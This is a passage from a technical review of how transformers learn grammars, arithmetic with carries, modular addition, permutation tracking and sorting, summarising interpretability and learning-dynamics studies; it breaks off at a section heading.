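Training time can limit a network in the same way as training data. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, used strings of four symbols from a two-level tree and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the fourth. They supplied new strings at every step, so the data never ran out. In their grammars a parent a produces the pair (b, c) with probability proportional to

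exp(β E(a, b, c)),

where the values E are random but fixed for each grammar. The parameter β controls sparsity. At β = 1.2 the grammar is dense, meaning that each symbol spreads its probability over many pairs. At β = 6 it is sparse, and a handful of pairs take nearly all the probability. The time to learn depended on the vocabulary size V as follows:

| Grammar | Steps to learn from the third symbol | Steps to learn from all three symbols |
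|---|---|---|
| Dense | proportional to V | proportional to V³ |
| Sparse | proportional to √V | proportional to √V |

In a dense grammar, the network first learned to predict the fourth symbol as well as the third symbol alone allows, while ignoring the first two. Its loss then plateaued. With 48 symbols, the loss did not fall again until the number of training steps had grown roughly a thousandfold. With 64 symbols, the second stage was still incomplete when the training budget ran out. Stopping on the plateau would leave a nearly perfect bigram predictor, and the flat loss curve would make it look as if learning had finished.

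Sparse grammars had no plateau, even though the first two symbols carried relatively more information in them than in the dense grammar. They also needed fewer attention layers. At β = 6, one layer did as well as two, whereas at β = 2 the one-layer network never reached the lowest possible loss.

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta explain why the times grow as V and √V by using a plain table of scores trained with Adam, a common optimizer that scales each parameter's steps according to the size of its recent gradients. Ordinary gradient descent would give V² and V for the same table, so the times depend on the optimizer as well as the grammar. They have not yet derived the V³ growth.

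Plateaus of this kind also appear when the language itself is local. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) drew a new n-gram language for every string, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from that string. In `abcbbab`, the earlier b's are followed once each by c, b and a, so a bigram predictor gives each of these symbols a probability of one third of coming next. A trigram predictor uses the last two symbols, `ab`, which appeared once before and were followed by c, so it predicts c.

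They construct a two-layer transformer that carries out this search. In the first layer, one head copies the symbol one place back, another copies the symbol two places back, and so on. The second layer attends to earlier positions with a matching history and averages the symbols found there. Switching off the heads that look furthest back turns an n-gram predictor into a k-gram predictor, where k is smaller than n.

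Varre and colleagues then prove that training has almost no reason to leave such a point. The gradient of the loss is the average, over all strings, of

⟨p_θ − p, ∂ log p_θ⟩,

where p_θ is the network's prediction, p the true distribution of the next symbol, and ∂ log p_θ the effect of a small change to a parameter. At a k-gram predictor, that effect depends only on the language and the last k − 1 symbols. Among strings from one language that share those symbols, the predictor is too high for some and too low for others, and the errors cancel. Long strings and large weights make the cancellation nearly complete, which is why Varre and colleagues call these points "near-stationary".

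In their experiment, a network with two heads learned trigram languages over five symbols. Both heads first attended equally to all earlier symbols, then shifted to the previous symbol, and the loss stayed at the bigram level for a long time. Finally, one head shifted to the symbol two places back, and the loss dropped again. The theorem explains why training slows down at the shorter window, but it does not predict when the slowdown will end.

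### Levels of the tree in a larger network

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, observed the same order earlier in much larger trees. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers, on random-looking grammars with seven levels. The strings use only three symbols but can be hundreds of symbols long. The same short sequence could often have come from several parent symbols, so a network needs wide context to parse the strings.

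To see what the network had learned, they trained linear predictors to read from its last layer which hidden symbol stood above each position at each level. Even an untrained network allows fairly good guesses, because each level has only three symbols and the predictors combine information from the whole string. The table gives the accuracy for the hardest grammar:

| Level | Untrained network | 2,500 steps | 25,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
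|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, just above the string | 71.3% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 84.2% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 44.6% | 57.2% | 90.6% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 59.9% | 76.3% | 84.4% |
| 2, just below the root | 68.6% | 68.7% | 74.4% | 80.5% |

After 2,500 steps the network had almost mastered the lowest level, but the top two levels were no easier to read than in an untrained network. These figures show what information was present but not whether the network used it.

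The training task also affected how far up the tree a network got. DeBERTa, a model that fills in missing symbols using context from both sides, reached 77.5% at level 2 by the end of training, compared with 85.9% for GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that about 20 surrounding symbols are usually enough to identify a missing one, so the model can match patterns with little need to parse the whole string.

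Transformers do not always learn a grammar from the bottom up. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained small transformers on hand-designed grammars with recursion and tracked the loss on each subgrammar, the part of a grammar that starts from one of its hidden symbols. They prove that the total loss is a sum of losses on the subgrammars, and in their experiments these losses all fell in parallel. They point out that Cagnetta and Wyart used grammars without recursion and predicted only the last symbol.

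The two results may also measure different things. Subgrammars can improve side by side even if, within each one, the network learns neighbouring symbols before distant ones. Hand-designed grammars also usually have few rules per symbol, and learning on the sparse grammars of Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta showed no separate stages either. The networks of Schulz and colleagues still struggled most with deep recursion, even when they otherwise performed well.

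### Withholding patterns from training

An n-gram predictor has no estimate for a context that never occurred in its data, because both counts are zero. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested whether a transformer can predict correctly in such a case. The task used a cellular automaton, a row of 101 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all change at once. Each cell's next value was the parity of its own value and those of its two neighbours. This rule can be written as a table with eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray withheld one entry by ignoring the network's errors wherever that pattern occurred.

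Parity makes it impossible to fill the gap by similarity. Suppose the withheld pattern is 111, whose correct output is 1:

| Bits that differ from 111 | Patterns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| 2 | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| 3 | 000 | 0 |

If each pattern votes for its own output with a weight w(d) that never increases with the distance d, the votes for 1 minus the votes for 0 are

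3w(2) − 3w(1) − w(3) ≤ 0.

The vote can never favour the right answer. Gray proves similar results for nearest-neighbour methods, Gaussian kernels, Gaussian processes, decision trees and random forests. But the design does not exclude every simple predictor. One that assumes the output is the parity of some subset of the bits can work out the missing entry from the other seven.

The training data contained indirect evidence about the withheld entry. The two-layer transformer predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as input for the next. A wrong value for the withheld pattern therefore caused errors one step later in cells where errors counted. Gray checked that two steps were always enough to determine the withheld values and that one step never was.

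With 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs succeeded (reached at least 70% accuracy on the withheld pattern). Gray then withheld each of the six patterns that no run had recovered and trained for 220 passes. This time 47 of 60 runs succeeded, some with 100% accuracy. Four of the patterns were recovered in all ten runs, and the other two in three and four runs out of ten. Accuracy on the withheld pattern stayed near zero until the network was about 85% accurate elsewhere, probably because its other mistakes had hidden the indirect evidence.

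Networks more easily completed a rule with a wider neighbourhood, although the proof about similarity does not cover this rule. With 8 of its 32 patterns withheld, all ten runs succeeded and average accuracy was 96.7%. With 14 withheld, average accuracy was 99.8%, but with 16 it fell to 55.3% and no run succeeded. Networks trained to predict only one step ahead, with 8 patterns withheld, scored 63.1%, about the same as always giving the same answer. In that version, the training data gave no information about the missing entries, much as the bracket data of Li and colleagues did not distinguish Equal-Count from Nested.

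Gray also trained transformers on chains of two operations on whole numbers, such as a bitwise AND followed by a shift. Each network saw 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations in training. It had to infer the operations from the numbers, then write down the intermediate results and the names of the operations. Accuracy was 88% to 94% on the pairs seen in training. On the withheld pair it averaged 41.8%, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2% depending on the pair, while the best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%.

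The networks therefore did more than compare examples, but they had not fully learned the operations as separate, reusable parts. A program estimated a table for each operation from the same training examples and then tried every pair. It scored at least 99.2% on each of the seven withheld pairs that Gray lists.

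## Arithmetic: collections of heuristics in place of an algorithm

Looking only at nearby symbols works even better for adding numbers than for matching brackets. Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the digits of the two numbers, with i = 0 for the units, i = 1 for the tens and so on. The rule taught in school is

tᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ,

sᵢ = (tᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10,

cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(tᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋,

where sᵢ is a digit of the answer, cᵢ is the carry into place i, and c₀ = 0. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10.

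The carry is always 0 or 1, so a two-state automaton can track it by reading the digit sums from right to left. A sum of 8 or less sets the carry to 0, a sum of 10 or more sets it to 1, and a sum of 9 leaves it unchanged. Because no digit sum flips the carry, it behaves like one of the memory cells in Liu and colleagues' construction. A transformer can also compute the carry exactly in parallel by attending to the nearest place on the right whose digits don't add up to 9 and checking whether their sum is at least 10.

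### How rarely a distant carry matters

Suppose a network adding two random numbers uses only the w places to the right of the digit it is computing. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9, so each place has a one-in-ten chance of passing an incoming carry along. If all w places do so, which has a probability of 10⁻ʷ, the network cannot work out the carry, and a guess is right about half the time.

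With w = 3, the carry is uncertain for one digit in 1,000, and about one digit in 2,000 comes out wrong. For two random seven-digit numbers, the whole answer is right in about 99.8% of cases. For fifty-digit numbers it is still right in about 98%, so a length test on random numbers would hardly expose the shortcut. The sum 9999999 + 1 exposes it at once. Here the network assumes there is no carry whenever it cannot tell:

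| Place, counted from the right | 8th | 7th | 6th | 5th | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two digits | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| True carry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry with w = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit with w = 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer is 9,990,000 instead of 10,000,000. Assuming a carry instead would fix this sum but break 9999990 + 5.

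A network trained on random decimal sums gains little accuracy by checking more places for a carry, since going from three places to four corrects only about one digit in 2,200. The gain is much larger in binary addition, one of the tasks in Altabaa and colleagues' comparison, because half of all pairs of bits pass the carry along.

### One-digit lookahead in language models

Language models write an answer from left to right, but the first digit of a sum may depend on the digits in every other column. In 147 + 255, for example, the tens digits add up to 9, so the answer begins with 3 or 4 depending on the units. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that three small models from 2023 and 2024 behave roughly as if they look only one digit ahead for a carry, which isn't enough to determine the first digit of 147 + 255.

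Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues gave them five sets of 100 sums, with a different pattern of carries in each set. The models usually got the hundreds digit right, but they often got it wrong when the tens digits added up to 9, whether or not a carry came from the units. While the models were writing the hundreds digit, linear predictors correctly identified the units digit of the answer from the models' internal vectors less than 24% of the time.

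Llama-3-8B represents up to three digits as a single token, so it can produce a three-digit answer in one step. On six-digit sums, it had the same difficulty with carries at the boundary between two tokens. Accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply when the carry started two places to its right.

Adding more numbers makes a short lookahead less useful. With k numbers, the carry from the units can be as large as ⌊9k/10⌋, which is 3 for four numbers. The tens digits alone then don't determine the carry into the hundreds when their sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. This happens in 30% of random cases, compared with 10% for two numbers. The models' accuracy on the first digit fell about as fast as a one-digit lookahead predicts.

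Gemma's accuracy on two numbers, 97.12% without an example in the prompt and 98.04% with one, is close to the 97.4% that Baeumel and colleagues predict, but their prediction is too high for random digits. It treats all 19 possible digit sums as equally likely, when 9 is the most common. With random digits, a one-digit lookahead plus a coin toss scores 95%. To reach 98%, Gemma would have to get about four in five of the uncertain cases right, so it probably does use some information about the units.

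### A shortcut extracted from a small network

*Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2023) trained a transformer to add one to a binary number. Starting from the right, every 1 becomes a 0 until the first 0, which becomes a 1, and the digits further left stay the same. For example, 1011 becomes 1100. The transformer had a two-layer encoder to read the number and a two-layer decoder to write the answer, and it trained on numbers up to 131,072.

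Zhang and colleagues worked out its procedure by interfering with the decoder as it wrote. When they changed bits that it had already written, it could still write the rest correctly. When they changed the positional encodings, it started the final run of zeros too early or stopped at once, so it relied more on position than on content. The procedure they reconstructed was:

1. Work out from the input where the answer should end and where the final run of ones begins.
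2. Copy the input up to the last 0 before that run, but not the 0 itself.
3. Write a 1, and then zeros up to the planned end.

This works for 1011 but not for 1111, which has no 0 before the run of ones and whose correct answer, 10000, is one bit longer than the input. The network failed on every input made up entirely of ones, the binary counterpart of 9999999 + 1. In 91% of all its failures, the answer was one 0 too short, as the reconstruction predicts. Only 17 of the numbers up to 131,072 consist entirely of ones, so the flaw has very little effect on accuracy over the training distribution. The program that Zhang and colleagues extracted therefore described the network well but was not a correct rule for adding one.

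Networks that read and wrote the bits in reverse order learned something closer to the rule. They wrote zeros up to the first 1 and then copied the rest of the input. When Zhang and colleagues changed one of those zeros to a 1, the network switched to copying in about 93% of cases. In this order, the carry moves in the same direction as the network writes.

A low learning rate also made networks that used the normal order follow the reconstructed procedure less consistently on longer numbers. When the training data contained only short carries, the low rate made their test accuracy fall more steeply, although their training accuracy was nearly perfect.

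A second task was to list the labels in a tree. For example, a tree with `a` at the top, `c` below it on the left and `t` below it on the right is written roughly as `a(c)(t)`. Listing the top label first gives `a`, `c`, `t`, the same order as in the string, so a network can copy the labels and skip the brackets. Listing the left branch first gives `c`, `a`, `t`, so the network must go back to `a` after listing `c`. The networks handled the first order on new trees but failed completely on the second.

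### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the procedure that language models trained on ordinary text use for arithmetic. They gave prompts such as "226 − 68 =" to Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with no extra training on arithmetic. These models represent each number up to some limit (1,000 for Llama3-8B) as a single token. The prompts stayed within that limit, so the models produced each answer in one step and never had to carry from one generated digit to the next.

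Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the components that matter. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced the output of a single component with its output on another prompt, and measured how far the probabilities shifted towards the other prompt's answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the feed-forward networks in the middle and later layers produced the answer. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other components with their averages, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave to the correct answer.

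They then examined individual neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward network adds a fixed vector to the output in proportion to its activity. For each of the four operators, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers. They plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of input numbers and found many simple patterns. Some neurons responded when an input was even or fell within a certain range, and others responded to properties of the result. For example, one neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range.

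Nikankin and colleagues defined a list of such patterns and assigned a neuron to a pattern if the prompts that activated it most overlapped enough with the prompts that fit the pattern, using a 60% threshold. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. No single pattern gives the answer to 226 − 68, but several together can. If one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results ending in 8, and a third boosts results below 165, then 158 is the only result that all three boost.

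Two ablation experiments tested whether the patterns matter:

- Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, on prompts that fit the type. Other prompts suffered less.
- Removing neurons whose patterns fit one particular prompt did far more damage to the answer than removing the same number of important neurons whose patterns did not fit.

Llama3-8B had suitable heuristics even when it got an answer wrong. Wrong answers had slightly more matching neurons than right ones, but those neurons gave the correct number a smaller total boost. Earlier training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B showed no sign of a different method that the heuristics later replaced. The neurons still in use at the end of training already accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution, on average, at each earlier checkpoint.

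Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorized table of answers. The 96% figure shows that they found the right components, but not that the patterns fully describe what those components compute. A neuron can match a pattern on 60% of the prompts that activate it most strongly and do something else on the rest. The researchers also chose the patterns by eye, and they note that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

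### Compact algorithms for modular addition

Small networks trained on a single arithmetic task can learn a much more orderly solution. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model first memorized these pairs and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

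The network had learned to add angles. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. To combine two numbers with angles α and β, it uses the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the corresponding identity for the sine. It then scores each candidate answer c by adding up cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

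A single value of k would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. When the scores for all five values are added with equal weights, the same wrong answer gets about 1.4 and the correct one gets 5. Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing these five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

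A network can also solve this task in other ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the Clock and describe a second one, the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network again places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint of the two points:

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The line from the centre through the midpoint depends only on the sum, so the network can find the answer from the "slice" the midpoint falls in. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference a − b. When the two numbers lie opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre and doesn't identify a slice. On a clock face, this happens for both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one Pizza network trained on addition modulo 59,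 a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

The Clock needs to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which a feed-forward network can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues found the Clock in a standard one-layer transformer and the Pizza in a version with constant attention. With the same training data, changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one to the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

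A network can also look disorderly because researchers have analysed it in the wrong terms. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the networks turn multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. When researchers analyse the networks using these exponents instead of the original numbers, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into clear groups.

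### Whether the accounts conflict

The bag of heuristics might also be a compact algorithm described in the wrong terms. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, nearly the same models as Nikankin and colleagues. They found that the models represent a number with a linear component and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and they argue that the models add numbers from 0 to 99 with a form of the Clock. In GPT-J, replacing the activity of the most important neurons with fitted waves preserved roughly 75% of the performance obtained with their real activity.

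Kantamneni and Tegmark say the Clock may be one method among several. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and the representation of the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. None of the models was always correct, even on two-digit numbers. Accuracy was 80.5% for GPT-J, 77.2% for Pythia and 98.0% for Llama.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the addition step in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's feed-forward network. Switching them off reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that network reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors when both numbers were large. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons in each group together indicate the sum's position within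 that period.

Llama uses the same neurons to answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. It computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues could insert the internal result of a month question into an ordinary addition prompt and get the model to write the sum. This gave the correct sum for 63% of the month questions that Llama had answered incorrectly, such as which month comes twenty months after October. For many of these questions, the model could add correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

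Two of the 28 neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. Removing them moves some of the probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. Nikankin and colleagues would classify such a neuron as a heuristic for results with a certain remainder, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it part of a wave with period 2. Both descriptions can be true of the same neuron, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

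The main disagreement is about how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe largely independent rules that each add a little support for an answer, whereas Feucht and colleagues describe a coordinated calculation that the model reuses across tasks. The evidence for the coordinated account is strong for addition up to 100, but it covers one layer of one model. Nikankin and colleagues studied four operators and larger numbers, and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it. A shared mechanism for small sums could exist alongside many specialized rules.

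The networks trained on modular addition have a finite number of possible inputs, so a formula that is right on all 12,769 pairs is a complete solution. Ordinary addition, however, has no largest number. A language model might add numbers that each fit in one token by combining either heuristics or waves, but it still needs to carry to add longer ones.

### Evidence of a carry

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that research on addition circuits in language models has mostly avoided carries. No study it reviews found a mechanism that changes a digit of the answer and also updates the next carry correctly. Researchers have read carry information from internal vectors but have not shown that the model uses it. The paper also cites strong evidence that carries remain difficult even for frontier reasoning models.

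A small network built for multiplication provides better evidence. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. Each column of a long multiplication sums as many as four products of digits, and the carry can reach 30. Three training runs with spaces between the digits got 89%, 80% and 78% of whole answers right, while a single run without spaces got 1%. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one.

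At these positions, the network's internal vectors formed a ring ordered by carry size. To test whether the network used these vectors, the researchers replaced them with vectors from another multiplication with the same column sum but a different carry. For the thousands digit, a swap after the fifth layer changed the answer to the one implied by the new carry in 84% of cases. Because the column sums matched, this doesn't show whether the vector held the carry or the column total with the carry added. Most of the remaining errors were off by one, as they would be if the carry were slightly wrong.

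Satariyan and colleagues consider their result compatible with the bag-of-heuristics finding, because the language models in that study never trained on a format that gave the carry its own position. Writing out the steps of the calculation made the task even easier, and the network then reached 100% accuracy after 13,000 training steps.

### Numbering digits by their place

Spaces help a network compute a carry, but they don't help it find the right digits in longer numbers. In `147+255=`, the two tens digits are four symbols apart. In a sum of two seven-digit numbers they are eight apart, so a network that has learned to look four symbols back will pick the wrong digit. Some positional encodings solve this by giving digits with the same place value the same label, so the network can match the two tens digits directly however long the numbers are.

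Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, report that changes to positional encodings and other parts of the architecture have improved length generalization but not perfected it. For addition, aligned labels solve only part of the problem, because they identify which digits to add but not how far to the right the network must look for a carry. A network with perfect labels that looks only three digits to the right (w = 3) would get about 98% of random fifty-digit sums right but fail on 9999999 + 1.

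Ito and colleagues achieved exact generalization on another kind of arithmetic, with expressions such as `((2+3)*4)` and answers modulo 10. Their network has 924 parameters and applies a single layer repeatedly. In each pass it counts brackets to find the deepest level, evaluates every bracket at that level, and replaces each one with its result. It stops when no brackets remain.

The model was trained only on expressions nested one or two levels deep and tested on depths from 3 to 30, with 100 expressions at each depth. All ten training runs converged, and accuracy was 100%, even though some expressions had more than 18,000 symbols. Standard looped transformers trained on the same data scored between 10% and 23% at depth 3 and at most 5% at depth 10, compared with 10% for guessing.

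The difference comes largely from the architecture, into which Ito and colleagues built the procedure of working from the inside out. Training had to find the right values for counting brackets and a small table for adding and multiplying single digits. The task also avoids carries, because every intermediate result is a single digit. Ito and colleagues say their design does not directly support long addition, which would need another way to route information or an explicit representation of how carries depend on one another.

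## Permutations and sorting: two algorithms with the same training accuracy

A permutation rearranges a row of objects, and composing permutations means applying several in turn. The order matters, unlike in parity or modular addition. Starting from ABC, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the reverse order gives CAB.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on a million sequences of 100 permutations to predict the arrangement of the objects after each permutation. They used three objects in one version of the task and five in another. Most of their models started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text. The models learned one of two algorithms, and sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which.

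### Three swaps by two methods

Swapping positions 1 and 2 of ABC, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again gives BAC, BCA and finally CBA. A transformer that applied the swaps one at a time would need a layer for each permutation, and Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of this method.

The *associative algorithm* combines neighbouring permutations before it knows the arrangement they act on. The second and third swaps together move the last object to the front. In the next layer, the model combines this move with the first swap, which takes ABC to BAC and then to CBA. In general, position t after layer l holds

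h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1),

where h(t, 0) is the t-th permutation and the dot means "do the left one first". Each layer doubles the number of permutations covered, as in Liu and colleagues' logarithmic-depth construction.

The *parity-associative algorithm* starts with an easier question. Any given arrangement takes either always an even or always an odd number of swaps to reach, which splits the six arrangements of three objects into two groups:

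| Object in last place | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| C | ABC | BAC |
| B | CAB | ACB |
| A | BCA | CBA |

Three swaps make the result odd, so the answer is in the right-hand column. The model then finds the row by combining neighbours as before. The second and third swaps together move the object in second place to last place. The first swap moves A to second place, so A ends up last and the answer is CBA.

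In models of this type, the internal vectors for the six arrangements formed a triangular prism. Parity varied along the prism's length, and each of the three long edges connected a pair of arrangements. The pairs differed between models. Li, Guo and Andreas do not specify how a model combines information to find the part of the answer that parity does not determine.

### How patching and probes tell them apart

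The researchers traced the computation by using activation patching on pairs of sequences that differed only in their first permutation. While a model processed the second sequence, they replaced one layer's vectors at the first t positions with those from the first sequence and checked whether the answer switched.

If a model combines neighbours, the effect of the first permutation reaches position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. As this predicts, the stretch the researchers had to replace grew roughly exponentially with depth. In parity-associative models, this held only when the two final arrangements had the same parity. When the parities differed, replacing the early positions in the middle layers led to answers with the wrong parity, because the last position had already received the parity of the second sequence.

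Linear predictors, called probes, gave matching results. In parity-associative models, probes could recover the parity from early layers. Around the second layer, a probe for the full arrangement of three objects gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third, as expected if only the parity is known. In associative models, probes could recover the parity only from the last layer, if at all.

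The models' attention heads also differed. In a parity-associative model for three objects, one head favoured odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative model exceeded 4%. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that another algorithm could produce the same patterns, so the evidence is more useful for ruling out an algorithm than for proving that a model uses it.

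### Sequences longer than 100

Li, Guo and Andreas found that associative models tend to learn faster and generalize better to longer sequences. The associative models' accuracy on parity and on the full arrangement fell below 98% at the same length. Parity-associative models still predicted parity accurately at lengths where they got the full arrangement wrong, even though parity learned alone is notoriously hard to extend to new lengths.

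The associative models' accuracy also dropped steeply beyond the training length. Twelve layers of doubling could in principle cover 4,096 permutations, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to be the reason. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*. They measured how much training data networks need for modular addition and for permutations of five objects, and found that transformers largely learn a separate solution for each length. Data from one length helped little with others and sometimes did harm, whereas recurrent networks reused what they had learned. Models that shared more across lengths also did better on new lengths.

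### What steers a model to one algorithm

The difference appears early in training. Parity-associative models first learn the parity for the whole length and then the arrangement, while associative models improve on both together. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that simplified two-layer networks learn such tasks one algebraic component at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. Parity is one of the components for three objects, so learning it first fits that pattern, although the proof does not cover transformers.

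Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative algorithm if they had not.

Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which algorithm a model learned by training it on another task first. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative algorithm. Models first trained on artificial documents in which certain permutations tended to occur together always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on random documents made no difference.

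Training on short sequences first did not control which algorithm the models learned, but it showed when the two algorithms begin to differ. Five GPT-2 models trained on the first 10 steps, then on 25, 50 and 100. After the second stage, all five handled 25 steps perfectly, but only the two that ended up learning the associative algorithm could also handle 50. The other three ended up learning the parity-associative algorithm.

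The effect of pretraining may depend on how the task is written. When Li, Guo and Andreas used sentences such as "Swap positions 2 and 3", the pretrained Pythia model showed signs of the parity-associative algorithm and the one without pretraining looked associative, the reverse of the usual pattern. They examined only one model of each kind. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* finds that, in more realistic stories with several changes of state, models gather the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear. It finds neither step-by-step updates nor states built up across layers.

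### Sorting with a layer to spare

Sorting gives a sharper contrast because one of the two algorithms generalizes almost perfectly. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to read distinct whole numbers in random order and write them from smallest to largest. After writing 7, for example, the model must find the smallest number in the input greater than 7. A single attention layer can do this, but the researchers used two layers, with one head each and no positional encoding.

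All the models were trained on lists of 16 numbers and reached 100% accuracy at that length. The training data was in the same order for every model, and only the initial weights differed. Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer. Some models still sorted every list correctly, while the others got almost none right. Removing the first attention layer made every model fail.

The *single-stage* models needed only the first attention layer, and the *two-stage* models needed both. Unlike the single-stage models, the two-stage models sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, up to lists containing every number in the vocabulary.

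### Why long lists are harder

Longer lists are also more crowded. If a list contains K different numbers chosen at random from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

(N + 1) / (K + 1),

and the probability that two neighbours differ by exactly 1 is K/N. For N = 256 this gives:

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Neighbours that differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
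| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

A list of 16 numbers contains about one consecutive pair on average, so single-stage models must be able to handle an isolated pair. But training lists rarely contain many numbers that are close together. A run of eight consecutive numbers should appear only about twice in the roughly 250 million training lists. The probability that all 16 numbers in a list are consecutive is about one in 4 × 10²².

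Gatmiry and colleagues could therefore expose the failure without making the lists longer. Two-stage models could sort shuffled lists of consecutive numbers, but single-stage models could not, even when the lists were short. Single-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers chose the next number correctly 89% of the time when the numbers were all consecutive. If the errors were independent, these models would sort fewer than 3% of such lists without a mistake. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64, where close numbers are more common, made no errors on this test.

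Earlier work had reported the two difficulties separately. *Neural Execution Engines* (2020) reports that a transformer trained to sort lists of up to eight numbers confused close values, and that its accuracy fell below 10% on lists of 100. Gatmiry and colleagues connect the two difficulties, because longer lists contain more close values.

### How the second layer helps

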